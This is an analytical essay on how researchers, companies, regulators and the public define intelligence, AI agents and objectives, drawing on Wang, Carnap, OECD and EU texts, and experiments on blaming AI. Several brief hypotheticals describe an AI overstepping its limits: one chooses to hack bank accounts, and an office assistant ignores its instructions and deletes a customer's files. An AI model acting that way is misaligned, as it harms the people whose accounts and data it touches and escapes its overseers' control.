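Wang chooses the last approach and defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system must be finite, work in real time, and be open to tasks that nobody prepared it for. A person driving through an unfamiliar city works under these conditions, because she can attend to only a few things at once, must react to traffic in real time, and may find a road closed without warning. A sorting program does not work under these conditions, because it already has a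 procedure that always works and enough time to carry it out.

Wang uses "adaptation" to mean a system's attempt to adjust to its past experience within its own lifetime, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The evolution of a species therefore does not count. If the future turns out very different from the past, the adjustments may make things worse and still be adaptive. Wang's online book instead defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals under the same conditions. A system that learns sensibly from experience and then fails because its surroundings suddenly change is adapting but not achieving its goals.

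The choice of definition also affects the debate about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses humans. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, the set for machines can keep growing while the human set stays much the same. If it is a set of principles that we understand well enough to build into a machine, Wang thinks there can be no higher kind of intelligence that we could never comprehend. Machines could still surpass us under this definition, because Wang allows degrees of intelligence, and a machine that adapted more efficiently than any person would be more intelligent by his measure. The definition only rules out calling something intelligent if it works on entirely different principles, however capable it is.

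### What Wang's critics objected to

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, offer two counterexamples. A Resilient Expert has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short of knowledge or resources. Navigating bees come close, since they use landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarity of light on cloudy days, and a record of their own speed and direction. A Fragile Genius does something impressive but copes badly with uncertainty, like an imagined composer who writes dazzling symphonies but cannot reliably find food or clothes. Crosby and Shevlin think we would call both the expert and the genius intelligent, so they recommend giving more weight to how hard a system's tasks are and how well it performs them.

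Wang can partly answer the first case by pointing to the word "capacity". An expert who learned everything through experience may keep the capacity to adapt even if she never needs it again. In Rapaport, Daniel Schlegel makes a similar point, noting that without this word an action would stop being intelligent once the system understood it well enough. But this answer doesn't cover an expert that got all its methods from evolution and cannot learn new ones. Wang has to call such a creature instinctive, however sophisticated it is. This departure from ordinary usage is a drawback, but it doesn't refute an explication. Critics would also need to show that a concept including such creatures is at least as useful.

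In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, Sutton (2020) turned to McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who had earlier defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This definition again makes the ability to reach goals central, as Wang's book does but his 2019 definition does not.

Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, questions the exactness of Wang's definition. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, describes it as "highly compact", but Stone finds that readers need about two and a half pages of explanation to understand it. The phrase "adapt to its environment", for instance, does not by itself convey anything about beliefs, tasks or problems. This is a fair criticism of the single sentence, but less so of the whole definition, since an author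 may define its terms separately. More fundamentally, Stone accepts Wang's definition as "a" definition of AI but not as "the" definition, because a narrow one can become an excuse for deciding what counts as AI research. He would rather have many working definitions exist side by side. Wang grants that no working definition is the correct one, so he and Stone disagree mainly about whether researchers should still try to rank these definitions.

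Rapaport complains that Wang defines "intelligence" but leaves "artificial" undefined. He proposes defining AI as computational cognition, the study of how much of cognition a computer can carry out, including abilities and states such as belief, emotion, memory and planning. Wang would object that these concepts are vague. Rapaport replies that making them precise is part of the work of AI and the other cognitive sciences. On this view, researchers can start with a rough list and expect to make it exact by the end. That seems reasonable for naming a field, but it doesn't much help someone who has to decide today whether a particular machine qualifies as AI.

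### Three definitions of an intelligent agent

The criteria are easier to judge when we apply them to definitions that compete. Here are three definitions of an intelligent agent:

1. *Imitation.* It is a system whose conversation people cannot distinguish from a human being's. This turns Alan Turing's test into a definition. Turing himself regarded passing as enough to show intelligence, but not as necessary for it.
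2. *Three functions.* It continuously perceives changing conditions, acts to affect them, and reasons in order to interpret what it perceives and choose its actions. This is close to Barbara Hayes-Roth's 1995 definition, one of the ten that Franklin and Graesser compared.
3. *Adaptation.* It is an agent that adapts to its environment while its knowledge and resources are insufficient. This applies Wang's definition to agents.

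To judge similarity, we can compare their verdicts on a few cases:

| System | Imitation | Three functions | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult human | yes | yes | yes |
| A crow that learns to open a box | no | yes, if working out the latch is reasoning | yes |
| A champion chess program that never changes | no | yes, if searching through moves is reasoning | no |
| A thermostat | no | only if a reflex is reasoning | no |

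The imitation definition is simple and fairly exact. Once we settle who the judges are and how long they may talk, we can run the test and count the results. But it isn't very similar to ordinary usage, because most people would say that a crow can be intelligent, even though it would fail the test. The definition isn't very fruitful either, unless the aim is to build a machine that people mistake for a human.

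The definition with three functions matches ordinary usage better and gives an engineer a useful list of parts to build, but it is inexact. Franklin and Graesser observe that, if we interpret reasoning broadly, the design allows for reflexes as well as planned actions. Three of the four verdicts in its column depend mostly on what "reasoning" means, which the definition leaves open.

The adaptation definition handles the crow and the thermostat without relying on "reasoning". It is also fruitful in Wang's sense, since it guided the design of his reasoning system, NARS, which has to work out each task with whatever knowledge and time it has. But it is less similar to ordinary usage because it excludes the chess program, which many people would call intelligent. It is also less exact than it looks, because we still have to decide how much change in behavior counts as adapting.

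None of the three definitions is best on every criterion, and Carnap gives no rule for weighing similarity, exactness and fruitfulness. Wang compares the final choice to a weighted sum in which each researcher sets the weights subjectively. A definition's purpose can at least narrow the choice. A team building a machine that learns on the job has good reason to prefer adaptation. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) uses criteria drawn from Carnap for another purpose, comparing human and artificial intelligence fairly. Chen considers existing definitions too human-centered and unsuitable for empirical comparison. A definition that didn't allow measurement would be a poor choice for that purpose, even if it guided engineers well.

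### Does a stipulated concept change the subject?

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication can miss the point of a philosophical question. People who are puzzled by an everyday concept want to understand that concept, and a tidier scientific one does not help them. He compared offering them the scientific concept to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart.

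Suppose a child asks whether the robot vacuum cleaner really wants the floor to be clean. An engineer answers that it does, because engineers use "wants" to mean that the machine chooses actions that score well on its performance measure. Even if the answer is true and the child understands it, the child still doesn't know whether the machine has anything like their own wish for ice cream.

Carnap replied by comparing everyday language to a pocketknife, which is handy for many jobs, though a specialized tool works better for some of them. A biologist who needs a very thin slice of tissue uses an instrument made for that purpose. Nobody complains that she has changed the subject from cutting, because the instrument gives her the slice she wanted.

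This reply works as long as the new concept helps with what the person asking wants to find out. If a buyer asks what the vacuum cleaner wants because she would like to know whether it will go round a chair in its path, a technical concept of an objective can serve her better than the everyday one. We can test whether the machine finds another route when the usual one is closed. If her daughter asks because she worries that it is cruel to trap the machine in a corner, the technical concept does not help, since it was never meant to settle whether the machine can suffer. Explication therefore answers Strawson's objection for questions of prediction and design, but not for every question that uses the word "want".

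Wang's rule that a definition of intelligence must apply to normal human beings does little to ensure that the definition is about intelligence. Defining an intelligent agent as anything that weighs more than ten kilograms would include every normal adult. That definition is bad because it serves none of the purposes for which people distinguish intelligent agents from other things, such as predicting what they will do or deciding whether to reason with them.

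### Useless definitions and misleading words

A stipulated definition can be useless even though it isn't false. If I stipulate that every machine heavier than ten kilograms is an intelligent agent, I learn nothing about heavy machines, and someone will probably misunderstand me.

Misunderstanding is most likely when the stipulated word already has a rich everyday meaning. In everyday speech an agent acts on purpose and can often be blamed for what it does. Neither feature is part of Russell and Norvig's definition. A reader who forgets this might reason as follows:

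1. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them.
2. This scheduling program does both, so it is an agent.
3. Agents are responsible for what they do.
4. So the program is responsible for the meeting it cancelled.

The first two steps use the technical sense, but the third is plausible only in the everyday sense, so the argument fails. Each step may still look fine to someone reading quickly.

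Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) distinguish these senses in *(No) Separation of Concerns* before reviewing 33 peer-reviewed philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents for an audience of software engineers. They use "agentic AI" as a technical term for goal-directed systems that use tools and work with some autonomy, while agency as philosophers understand it concerns intentional action and what an agent's mental states cause. They borrow from Mussgnug the point that the technical term does not signal any "philosophical notion of moral or epistemic agency".

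One paper in their review shows how close the two senses can be. It argues that questions about responsibility presuppose that AI systems are intelligent and can do things that deserve praise or blame. Such systems are "otherwise known as agents", and being an agent presupposes that they have or could have autonomy. The passage is conditional and ends by calling for a closer study of action and agency, so it does not commit the fallacy above. But "autonomy" could easily mislead a reader here. Wooldridge and Jennings used the word for operating without direct intervention, which a thermostat does without deserving any blame. Another paper that Cheong and colleagues quote addresses this by distinguishing kinds of autonomy. A system can be technically autonomous, in that it runs by itself, and yet only advise the people who make the decisions.

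The slide has practical consequences in software development. Cheong and colleagues note that when a coding agent adds a feature to a program, it also decides how long the feature will keep users' data. A developer may then approve the whole change without anyone having made that choice deliberately. If we take "decides" in its everyday sense, we may hold the coding agent responsible and overlook the developer who approved its work. Cheong and colleagues also recommend that teams record who approved what, which keeps responsibility with identifiable people however the team describes the software.

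AI researchers have long known that they can mislead themselves in the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott criticized colleagues for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". Someone who calls the main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to show, and may be the first person fooled. McDermott advised calling the loop something like "G0034" instead, and trying to convince people that G0034 performs some part of understanding.

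Researchers could also replace "agent" with a meaningless label, but suggestive names make programs and papers easier to follow. An explication keeps the old word partly because the new concept is meant to replace the old one in some of its uses. A less drastic method is to keep the word and use eliminability as a check. If a conclusion about agents follows from the stipulated meaning, it will still follow when we put the definition in place of the word. In the argument about the scheduling program, the third step then becomes "anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them is responsible for what it does". A thermostat fits that description, but hardly anyone would say it is responsible for what it does.

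## What do developers, regulators and the public mean by "agent"?

Readers can replace a word with its definition only if they know which definition the writer had in mind, and with "agent" they often don't. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Brinnae Bent compares two papers from the same prominent AI conference that both have the word in their titles. In the first, several large language models (LLMs, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) work in a hierarchy to reach medical decisions. In the second, agents learn by trial and error to play hide and seek and find treasure.

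Companies' definitions differ as well. Bent quotes the AI developer Anthropic, which defines agents as systems in which "LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, requires only that a system "uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application". Suppose a phone company uses an LLM to decide whether a customer's message goes to billing or to repairs, and ordinary software does everything else. This system seems to meet LangChain's definition, but Anthropic also expects the LLM to keep control over how it accomplishes its task.

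### Bent's requirements and dimensions

Bent proposes that a system must meet three requirements to be an agent at all:

- environmental impact: its actions change its environment in a lasting way that others can observe or measure;
- goal-directed behavior: it pursues objectives by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapts its goals to the environment;
- state awareness: it keeps a representation of the environment up to date, and this representation persists between interactions.

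A simple chatbot doesn't qualify as an agent because it only responds to what someone has just typed. Wooldridge's thermostat doesn't qualify either, since it doesn't plan or remember anything, nor does Russell and Norvig's two-square vacuum cleaner, which reacts only to the square it is on. But Bent counts a modern robot vacuum as an agent because it stores a map, plans its way around the house and returns to its charger.

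Bent then grades agents on five dimensions, each with a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level. She prefers the word "agenticness" for the result, since "agency" has moral and social meanings that she doesn't want to bring in. Her grades for two kinds of system, which she offers only as illustrations, are as follows:

| Dimension | Robot vacuum | LLM personal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction with the environment | threshold | intermediate |
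| Complexity of goals | threshold | intermediate |
| Consistency over time | intermediate | intermediate |
| Learning and adaptation | its weakest dimension | threshold |
| Autonomy | intermediate | intermediate |

This tells a reader much more than the word "agent" alone. But Bent does not apply her minimum requirements consistently. She excludes static expert systems, which give advice from stored knowledge, partly because they don't learn. However, learning is not one of the three requirements, and by her own account the robot vacuum doesn't improve with experience either. She also rules out fixed targets, although the vacuum has a single cleaning objective. She could fix the first inconsistency by excluding expert systems only because they don't act on their environment. The second is harder to fix because she would have to explain how a system can adapt a goal that never changes.

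Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed four dimensions for describing AI agents in 2025: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A chess program can be highly autonomous during a game and still score low on generality because it only plays chess. Unlike Bent's scheme, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's has no separate dimensions for memory and learning. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, adopt Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition, on which agents can perform "increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed actions" in several domains with little external control. This definition is better for comparing systems than for classifying them, since "increasingly" sets no threshold for how complex or impactful a system's actions must be before it counts as an agent.

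### Have developers settled on a meaning?

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about LLMs, is more optimistic than Bent in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025). He had earlier collected 211 definitions of "agent" on Twitter and used an LLM to sort them into 13 groups. By September 2025 he noticed that he could use the word in conversation without explaining it. He settled on the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

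A tool here is an action that the LLM can request, such as running a program or searching the web. Other software carries out the request and returns the result to the LLM, which then requests another action or stops. For example, an agent given a faulty program to repair might run the program's tests, read the error message, edit a file and run the tests again, stopping when they pass. The record of earlier steps serves as the LLM's short-term memory.

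Willison considered adding that a user must set the goal. He decided against it because in some products one LLM already sets goals for another.

Willison claims agreement only among people who build software with LLMs. Elsewhere he still expects to hear agents compared to travel agents or described as replacements for staff. He rejects the second idea because only humans can be held accountable. He also names OpenAI as the largest source of confusion he knows. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, likes to describe agents as AI systems that can "do work for you independently". The company's "ChatGPT agent", launched in July 2025, operates a web browser, while its Agents SDK, a set of tools for programmers, comes close to Willison's definition. Altman's phrase would also cover a spam filter, which doesn't run tools in a loop.

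Later comparisons of company definitions support Willison only in part. *Lost in Definition*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares how companies and consultancies describe agents on seven features: autonomy, reliance on an LLM, learning, memory, planning, collaboration and perception. Only autonomy appears in every description, and the descriptions differ on what it requires. IBM and Amazon's cloud business recognize a range of agents, starting with simple ones that follow strict rules. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, whereas the consultancy McKinsey suggests that anyone who has asked an AI model for a sonnet has already used a rudimentary agent.

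*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) finds more agreement, and combines the documentation of six developers (Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta) into one definition. Under this definition, an agentic AI system pursues defined goals by perceiving its context, planning, and acting over several steps. It uses tools and other systems, needs little human intervention once someone has set its objectives, adapts to human feedback, and operates "within prescribed instructions and guardrails".

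But Osmond and Jego chose which elements counted as the consensus, so the result doesn't show that the six developers all use the word in this sense. Read literally, the last condition also implies that an office assistant that ignores its instructions and deletes a customer's files is not an agentic AI system, or at least that it stopped being one when it disobeyed. A regulator would want the definition to cover that case.

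In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental economic policy body, made a broader comparison of existing definitions in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, all 18 sources that the OECD reviewed mention objectives and outputs, while only four mention data. The sources therefore largely agree on which words belong in the definition. This is weaker evidence that they agree on what the words mean, because an "objective" could be what a user typed, what a developer rewarded during training, or what the system itself is trying to bring about.

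### One agent or several, and more or less autonomy

People also disagree about what "agentic" means. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed. Agentic AI generally means several such agents that divide up a task and coordinate over a longer period. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes a similar distinction, and Inria (2026), a French research institute, reports that all the definitions it compared emphasize collaboration between agents. Osmond and Jego object that a single system with tools and a goal is already agentic, and cite Anthropic and Google in support.

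Suppose one LLM plans a customer's holiday and books the flight and the hotel. The OECD would call this an AI agent, but probably not agentic AI. If the developer divides the work between a planner, a flight booker and a hotel booker, the system becomes agentic AI, even though the customer gets the same bookings. So the number of parts is a poor guide to what a system can do. That number may matter more after a mistake, when someone has to find out which part caused it.

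Osmond and Jego also deny that autonomy is a matter of degree. In their view, an agent differs in structure from a model that answers once, because the agent runs in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) instead places agents on a scale of autonomy and argues that the risks outweigh the benefits at the upper end.

These views are easier to reconcile than they look, because the same loop can run under more or less supervision. PPC Land lists four levels from the OECD paper. At the first, a system only makes recommendations. At the second, it acts if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the fourth, it acts without any human involvement. A developer could move the holiday planner from the second level to the fourth by removing a confirmation button, without changing the loop. Osmond and Jego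 also treat agency as a matter of degree when they call a small model with a loop and permission to change a database "highly agentic".

### Who sets the objectives, according to the law

Legislators have mostly avoided the word "agent". Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI, and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office acknowledges that the term has no formal legal definition. Existing laws instead define the broader terms "artificial intelligence" or "AI system". For example, a spam filter trained on labeled emails is an AI system under EU law, but neither Bent nor Willison would call it an agent.

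The legal definitions mention objectives but differ on who has to set them. The U.S. Code (2024) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". According to the rest of the definition, reproduced on the National Defense University's *Artificial Intelligence* page, such a system perceives real and virtual environments, turns its perceptions into models by automated analysis, and uses the models to formulate options for information or action.

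The OECD's 2019 definition had almost the same wording on objectives. In November 2023, its member countries approved a revision that replaced "human-defined" with "explicit or implicit", as the OECD's marked-up text shows. According to Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation*, the aims included aligning definitions more closely around the world and taking account of five years of technical progress. The EU's AI Act also uses the phrase "explicit or implicit".

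The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish explicit objectives from implicit ones. A developer encodes an explicit objective directly, for instance as a cost to minimize or a reward to accumulate. An implicit objective is unstated, but people may be able to deduce it from the system's behavior or underlying assumptions. It can arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment.

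The Commission also distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider intends for it. The objective of a company's virtual assistant may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department do its work. If someone gives it last year's documents, it can reach its objective without helping the department.

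Translators and terminologists at the Council of the EU, where member governments meet, have an entry for "goal-directed AI system", which the Irish terminology site Gaois reproduces. In the English version, a human gives the system its goal, and in the French version, a human defines the objective. The German version, based on a 2014 doctoral thesis about online games, mentions no human. It describes a system in which AI uses desirable states as a criterion for choosing future actions. A game character that retreats when injured, because its program ranks health above injury, fits the German version well. It fits the English version only if writing the program counts as giving the character a goal. Like Rosenbloom's "something desired", the German version doesn't say who finds the states desirable.

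| Text | Wording on objectives | Must a person set them? |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Code | "human-defined objectives" | yes |
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | yes |
| Risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, 2023 | "a given set of objectives" | not stated |
| OECD, 2023, and the EU AI Act | "explicit or implicit objectives" | no |
| Council of the EU, English and French | a goal that a human sets | yes |
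| Council of the EU, German | desirable states as a criterion for choosing actions | no |

### What each wording covers

The phrase "human-defined" in the US wording does not exclude systems that learn behavior nobody asked for. Suppose a company trains a video service to pick clips that people will watch to the end, and the service learns to favor clips that make them angry. The US wording covers this service because the company defined its objective, which was completed views.

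The phrase matters more when one machine sets another's objective. The OECD holds that we can always trace a system's objectives back to a human who began its development, but recognizes that some systems develop sub-objectives or set objectives for others. In the holiday example, the customer asks the planner for a week in Lisbon, and the planner tells the flight booker to find a cheap morning flight. Read strictly, the US definition doesn't cover the flight booker on its own, because no person defined that objective, but it does cover the planner and the booker together. Whether the definition covers a system therefore depends on where we draw the system's boundary, as Abel and colleagues argued about agency in general.

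The newer wording covers the flight booker either way. But if it lets us deduce an objective from behavior, we can deduce one for a thermostat, so requiring an objective excludes very little. The Commission's paragraphs on objectives give no method for telling a good deduction from a far-fetched one.

The AI Act excludes thermostats through another condition, that an AI system must infer how to generate its outputs. Its recitals say the definition should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Wooldridge's thermostat, with its two fixed rules, is such a system. Yet the Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI systems, and these draw conclusions from rules and facts that doctors supplied. It isn't obvious how to distinguish applying a person's rules from inferring from them.

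When the European Commission first published its guidelines on the definition of an AI system in February 2025, the Irish civil liberties group ICCL objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The Commission acknowledges that nobody should apply the definition mechanically and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret it authoritatively. It also promises, in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, to update the guidelines as new questions and uses arise.

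None of these definitions is universal. They apply to machines or engineered systems, although the Commission reads "machine-based" broadly enough to include biological systems that provide computing capacity. A dog's brain might count as "machine-based" on that reading, but a dog is not "designed to operate" with any level of autonomy.

Standards bodies are also revising their vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) treats "agent" as a concept of its own and discusses autonomy in a separate clause. ISO/IEC has drafted an amendment on generative AI, with a European edition due in March 2027, and registered a second amendment in October 2025. CIANum, a French advisory council on AI and digital policy, began its work on AI agents with *Artificial Intelligence in the Agentic Age* (2026), which treats a shared understanding of what an AI agent is as the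 first step toward answering questions about data protection and accountability.

### Buying, testing and overseeing "agents"

CSIS is concerned mainly with defense agencies, where a misunderstanding could be dangerous. An agency might ask for "agentic capabilities" without specifying what the system should do. One vendor could offer a chatbot and another a system that acts across several networks, and both would meet the request. Testers would have trouble setting a common standard if the word covered everything from a short script to an autonomous system that supports military decisions. Overseers might not know which legal reviews to carry out.

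Vendors can also gain by misusing the word. Calling basic automation an "agent" makes a modest product sound impressive, while calling a powerful system an "assistant" can help it escape scrutiny. CSIS supports these warnings with plausible reasoning about what could go wrong, but without records of purchases or tests that did go wrong. It doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, or how many of them a careful contract already prevents.

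CSIS proposes asking more specific questions about each system. Buyers would have to establish where it fits into an organization's work, what it may do without approval, whether it works with people or other agents, and who is responsible when it acts. They would also ask how earlier design choices shape its outputs and which human routines it disrupts. Vendors would answer on a standard sheet, and systems with more autonomy and access to critical systems would undergo harder tests.

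This would help even if nobody agreed on what an agent is. A contract could specify that a system may order spare parts worth up to $5,000 without approval, without using the word "agent". However, CSIS would require the classification for new programs that involve "planning, acting, or tool use", so officials would still have to decide whether, say, a route finder plans.

### How people judge an AI that acts by itself

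Developers and officials can define what they mean by "agent", but jurors and customers bring their everyday concepts. Carro and Lagnado tested some of these concepts in five experiments with native English speakers in the UK and the US. Participants read a story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much each caused the loss, deserved blame and could foresee the outcome. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without the user and without the AI system.

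In the first experiment, 50 participants read that a user told an AI to make money and that the AI chose to do so by hacking accounts. On average, they rated the AI 80.4 and the user 42.2 for causing the loss, and 78.4 and 45 for blame. These ratings do not match Willison's view that only humans can be accountable. Of the responses explaining the ratings, 26% referred to intention or foreseeability and 20% to autonomy.

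The second experiment varied how much the AI decided. Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159 people, but their final groups of 54, 56 and 52 add up to 162, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

| What the story says | AI: cause | User: cause | AI: blame | User: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chooses the goal and the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user chooses the goal, the AI chooses the hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
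| The AI chooses both | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants held the AI more responsible when it had more autonomy. But the user also changes between the first and second stories, from someone who orders a crime to someone who only asks for money. Participants may have blamed the user less for that reason, whatever they thought of the AI. The second and third stories give a better comparison because the user is innocent in both, and the causal ratings for those two did not differ significantly. Once the AI had chosen the crime, it seems to have mattered little to participants whether the AI or the user had set the goal. According to PPC Land, the OECD paper treats independent goal formulation as part of what separates agency from mere autonomy, but the participants' judgments did not reflect that distinction.

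In the third experiment, the AI and the human swapped roles. A human who hacked accounts on an AI's orders received an average of 87.1 for blame, while an AI that did so on a human's orders had received 47.5. Participants were evidently willing to blame an AI, but less than they blamed a human in the same role. One explanation Carro and Lagnado offer is that people think a human could have refused.

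The remaining experiments varied how much background the story gave. When the story included the AI's developer, who had ignored or skipped safety tests, participants gave the developer a high rating as a cause. Their ratings of the user fell, but those of the AI stayed about the same.

Other participants read a story that instead divided the AI into an LLM that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, they rated the tool higher than the LLM as a cause, at 78.4 against 68.7. Willison's definition would suggest more emphasis on the LLM, since it decides which tools to run. They rated the user at 25.0, about half the rating from the earlier group that read about an undivided AI. A lawyer could therefore affect how much responsibility jurors assign to a user just by describing the same software in more detail.

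These results come from ratings of one fictional crime by English speakers in two countries, so they provide little evidence about other cultures. Carro and Lagnado also didn't ask participants what "agent" means or whether real AI systems have goals. In the stories, they told participants explicitly that the AI had decided to do something. Participants accepted this description and blamed the AI accordingly, but they might not describe a real chatbot in the same way.

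### Why a law may use its own definition

On this evidence, no definition of "agent" is generally accepted. Many people who build LLM software may now mean roughly what Willison means. Outside that group, most definitions mention objectives and autonomy, but they differ on chatbots, single agents and who has to set the goal.

Lawmakers can adopt a definition without resolving this disagreement. The US definition applies "in this chapter", and the OECD offers its own for the purposes of its recommendation. Both are openly stipulative, so we should judge them by how well they assign duties and protections.

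That purpose can justify choices that would be odd in a science. A researcher who wants to know what makes a system goal-directed may start with the thermostat because it is the simplest possible case. Legislators have good reason to exclude it, since thermostat makers would otherwise have to comply with rules written for much riskier products. They must also anticipate evasion. If a law covered only explicit objectives, a developer might escape it by never writing the objective down, and the word "implicit" prevents this. Scientists don't have to guard against evasion, so they can insist on a precise test for objectives even if applying it takes months of laboratory work.

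A law can still cover the wrong systems for its purpose. Osmond and Jego criticize the G7, a group of large advanced economies, for concentrating on "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". An older model that runs in a loop and can change a bank's records may do more harm than a newer one that only writes text.

Regulators also have to be careful when they use scientific results. If researchers find that LLMs running tools in a loop often exceed their instructions, regulators have a reason to supervise such systems closely. But that finding is not evidence about spam filters or medical expert systems, even though all three count as AI systems under the AI Act.

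## When does a system have an objective?

The European Commission allows for objectives that people can only deduce from an AI system's behavior, but a careless observer can deduce an objective for almost anything. Since the 1940s, researchers have proposed several ways to tell sound deductions from far-fetched ones. Some depend only on what a system does, some on what happens inside it, and some on what it would do if circumstances changed.

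### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) described purpose in terms that apply to both animals and machines. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was not a success, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that act to close the gap between how things are and a goal.

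Rosenblueth and colleagues studied an object through its output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input, meaning any outside event that modifies it. This doesn't require knowing what the object thinks or feels. They held that all purposeful behavior requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal hold back outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. A thermostat has negative feedback because warm air changes the sensor's signal, which stops the heating. They count a machine that is aimed at a lamp but cannot detect light as behaving without feedback. If someone moves the lamp, the machine will still go to where the lamp used to be.

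Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, called their essay "highly original and provocative". One worry about the essay is that something like feedback occurs almost everywhere, even in a pond. When rain raises the water level, more water spills over the lip, and the level falls again. This looks like negative feedback, yet hardly anyone would say that the pond is trying to stay at a certain level.

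Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, imagine a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis if mechanical sensors and controls steered the car instead of a human driver. The example supports the claim that a machine can behave as purposefully as a person, but it doesn't show that everything with feedback does so, which the pond example puts in doubt.

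A stricter account could exclude the pond by requiring a signal separate from the power it controls. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, which looks back on this work, stresses that information is what goes around the circuit and that energy doesn't matter. A thermostat passes because a tiny electrical signal controls a furnace that has its own fuel. The pond fails because the weight of the water both "signals" that the level is high and pushes the water out. But a toilet cistern, whose float shuts off the water supply when the tank is full, also passes, so some very simple things have a purpose even under the stricter account.

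### A ball rolling downhill

One of the four conditions in the teaching text *Intelligent Systems* was that a system reaches its objectives more often than it would by chance. This condition alone may seem enough to test whether a system has an objective.

Suppose we divide a round valley into 100 equal patches, one of them at the bottom, and release a ball from a random place on the slope. If "pure chance" means that the ball is equally likely to end up on any patch, it would reach the bottom patch 1% of the time. A real ball gets there nearly every time, so it easily passes the test of doing better than chance.

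If "chance" means whatever the laws of physics would produce anyway, the ball does no better than chance, but neither does any other system. A thermostat also does exactly what those laws make it do, and so, presumably, does a mouse.

It also matters when we choose the objective. If the ball gets stuck in a hollow halfway down, we could decide afterwards that the hollow was its objective. Naming the objective before releasing the ball prevents this, but the ball still counts as having an objective, because anyone can predict that it will roll to the bottom. The comparison with chance shows only that an outcome is no accident, and many such outcomes happen without anything aiming at them.

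### When describing a goal helps us predict

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance compares explanations of a system's behavior rather than comparing the behavior with chance. We treat the system as rational, work out what it should believe in its situation and what it should want, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if the beliefs were true. The system has a goal if this method predicts its behavior well.

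The stance works very well for a chess program. Few people could predict the program's next move from the state of its circuits, but anyone who knows the game can predict that it will take an undefended queen. The stance adds nothing for the ball. If we suppose that the ball wants to be at the bottom, we can predict where it will end up, but we can predict that from mechanics too, along with how fast it will roll and where it will bounce.

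Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), used Dennett's idea to complete McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which relies on the word "goals" without explaining it. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, a system achieves goals if we understand it better from the results it brings about than from how it works inside. According to notes on the definition in *Rich Sutton*, whether a system has a goal depends on the relationship between observer and object, so a thermostat can have one for a tenant but not for the technician who repairs it.

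On this view, if engineers learned enough about a chess program to predict every move from its code, the program would apparently stop having a goal for them, which is odd because the program itself wouldn't have changed. A defender can reply that the pattern remains even if someone no longer needs it. Suppose a perfect physical simulation of a commuter predicts that she will take the bus if the trains stop, and a taxi if the buses stop too. It would still be true that all these journeys end at her office, and a person who knew only that could predict a good deal. This reply seems right to me as a defense of patterns, but it doesn't establish which patterns are goals, since the ball's many paths also all end at the bottom of the valley.

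### What a system does and what makes it do so

Two robot vacuum cleaners might both return to their chargers when their batteries run low. One follows the wall until it bumps into the charger. The other stores the charger's position on a map and works out a route. In an ordinary room we might not notice the difference.

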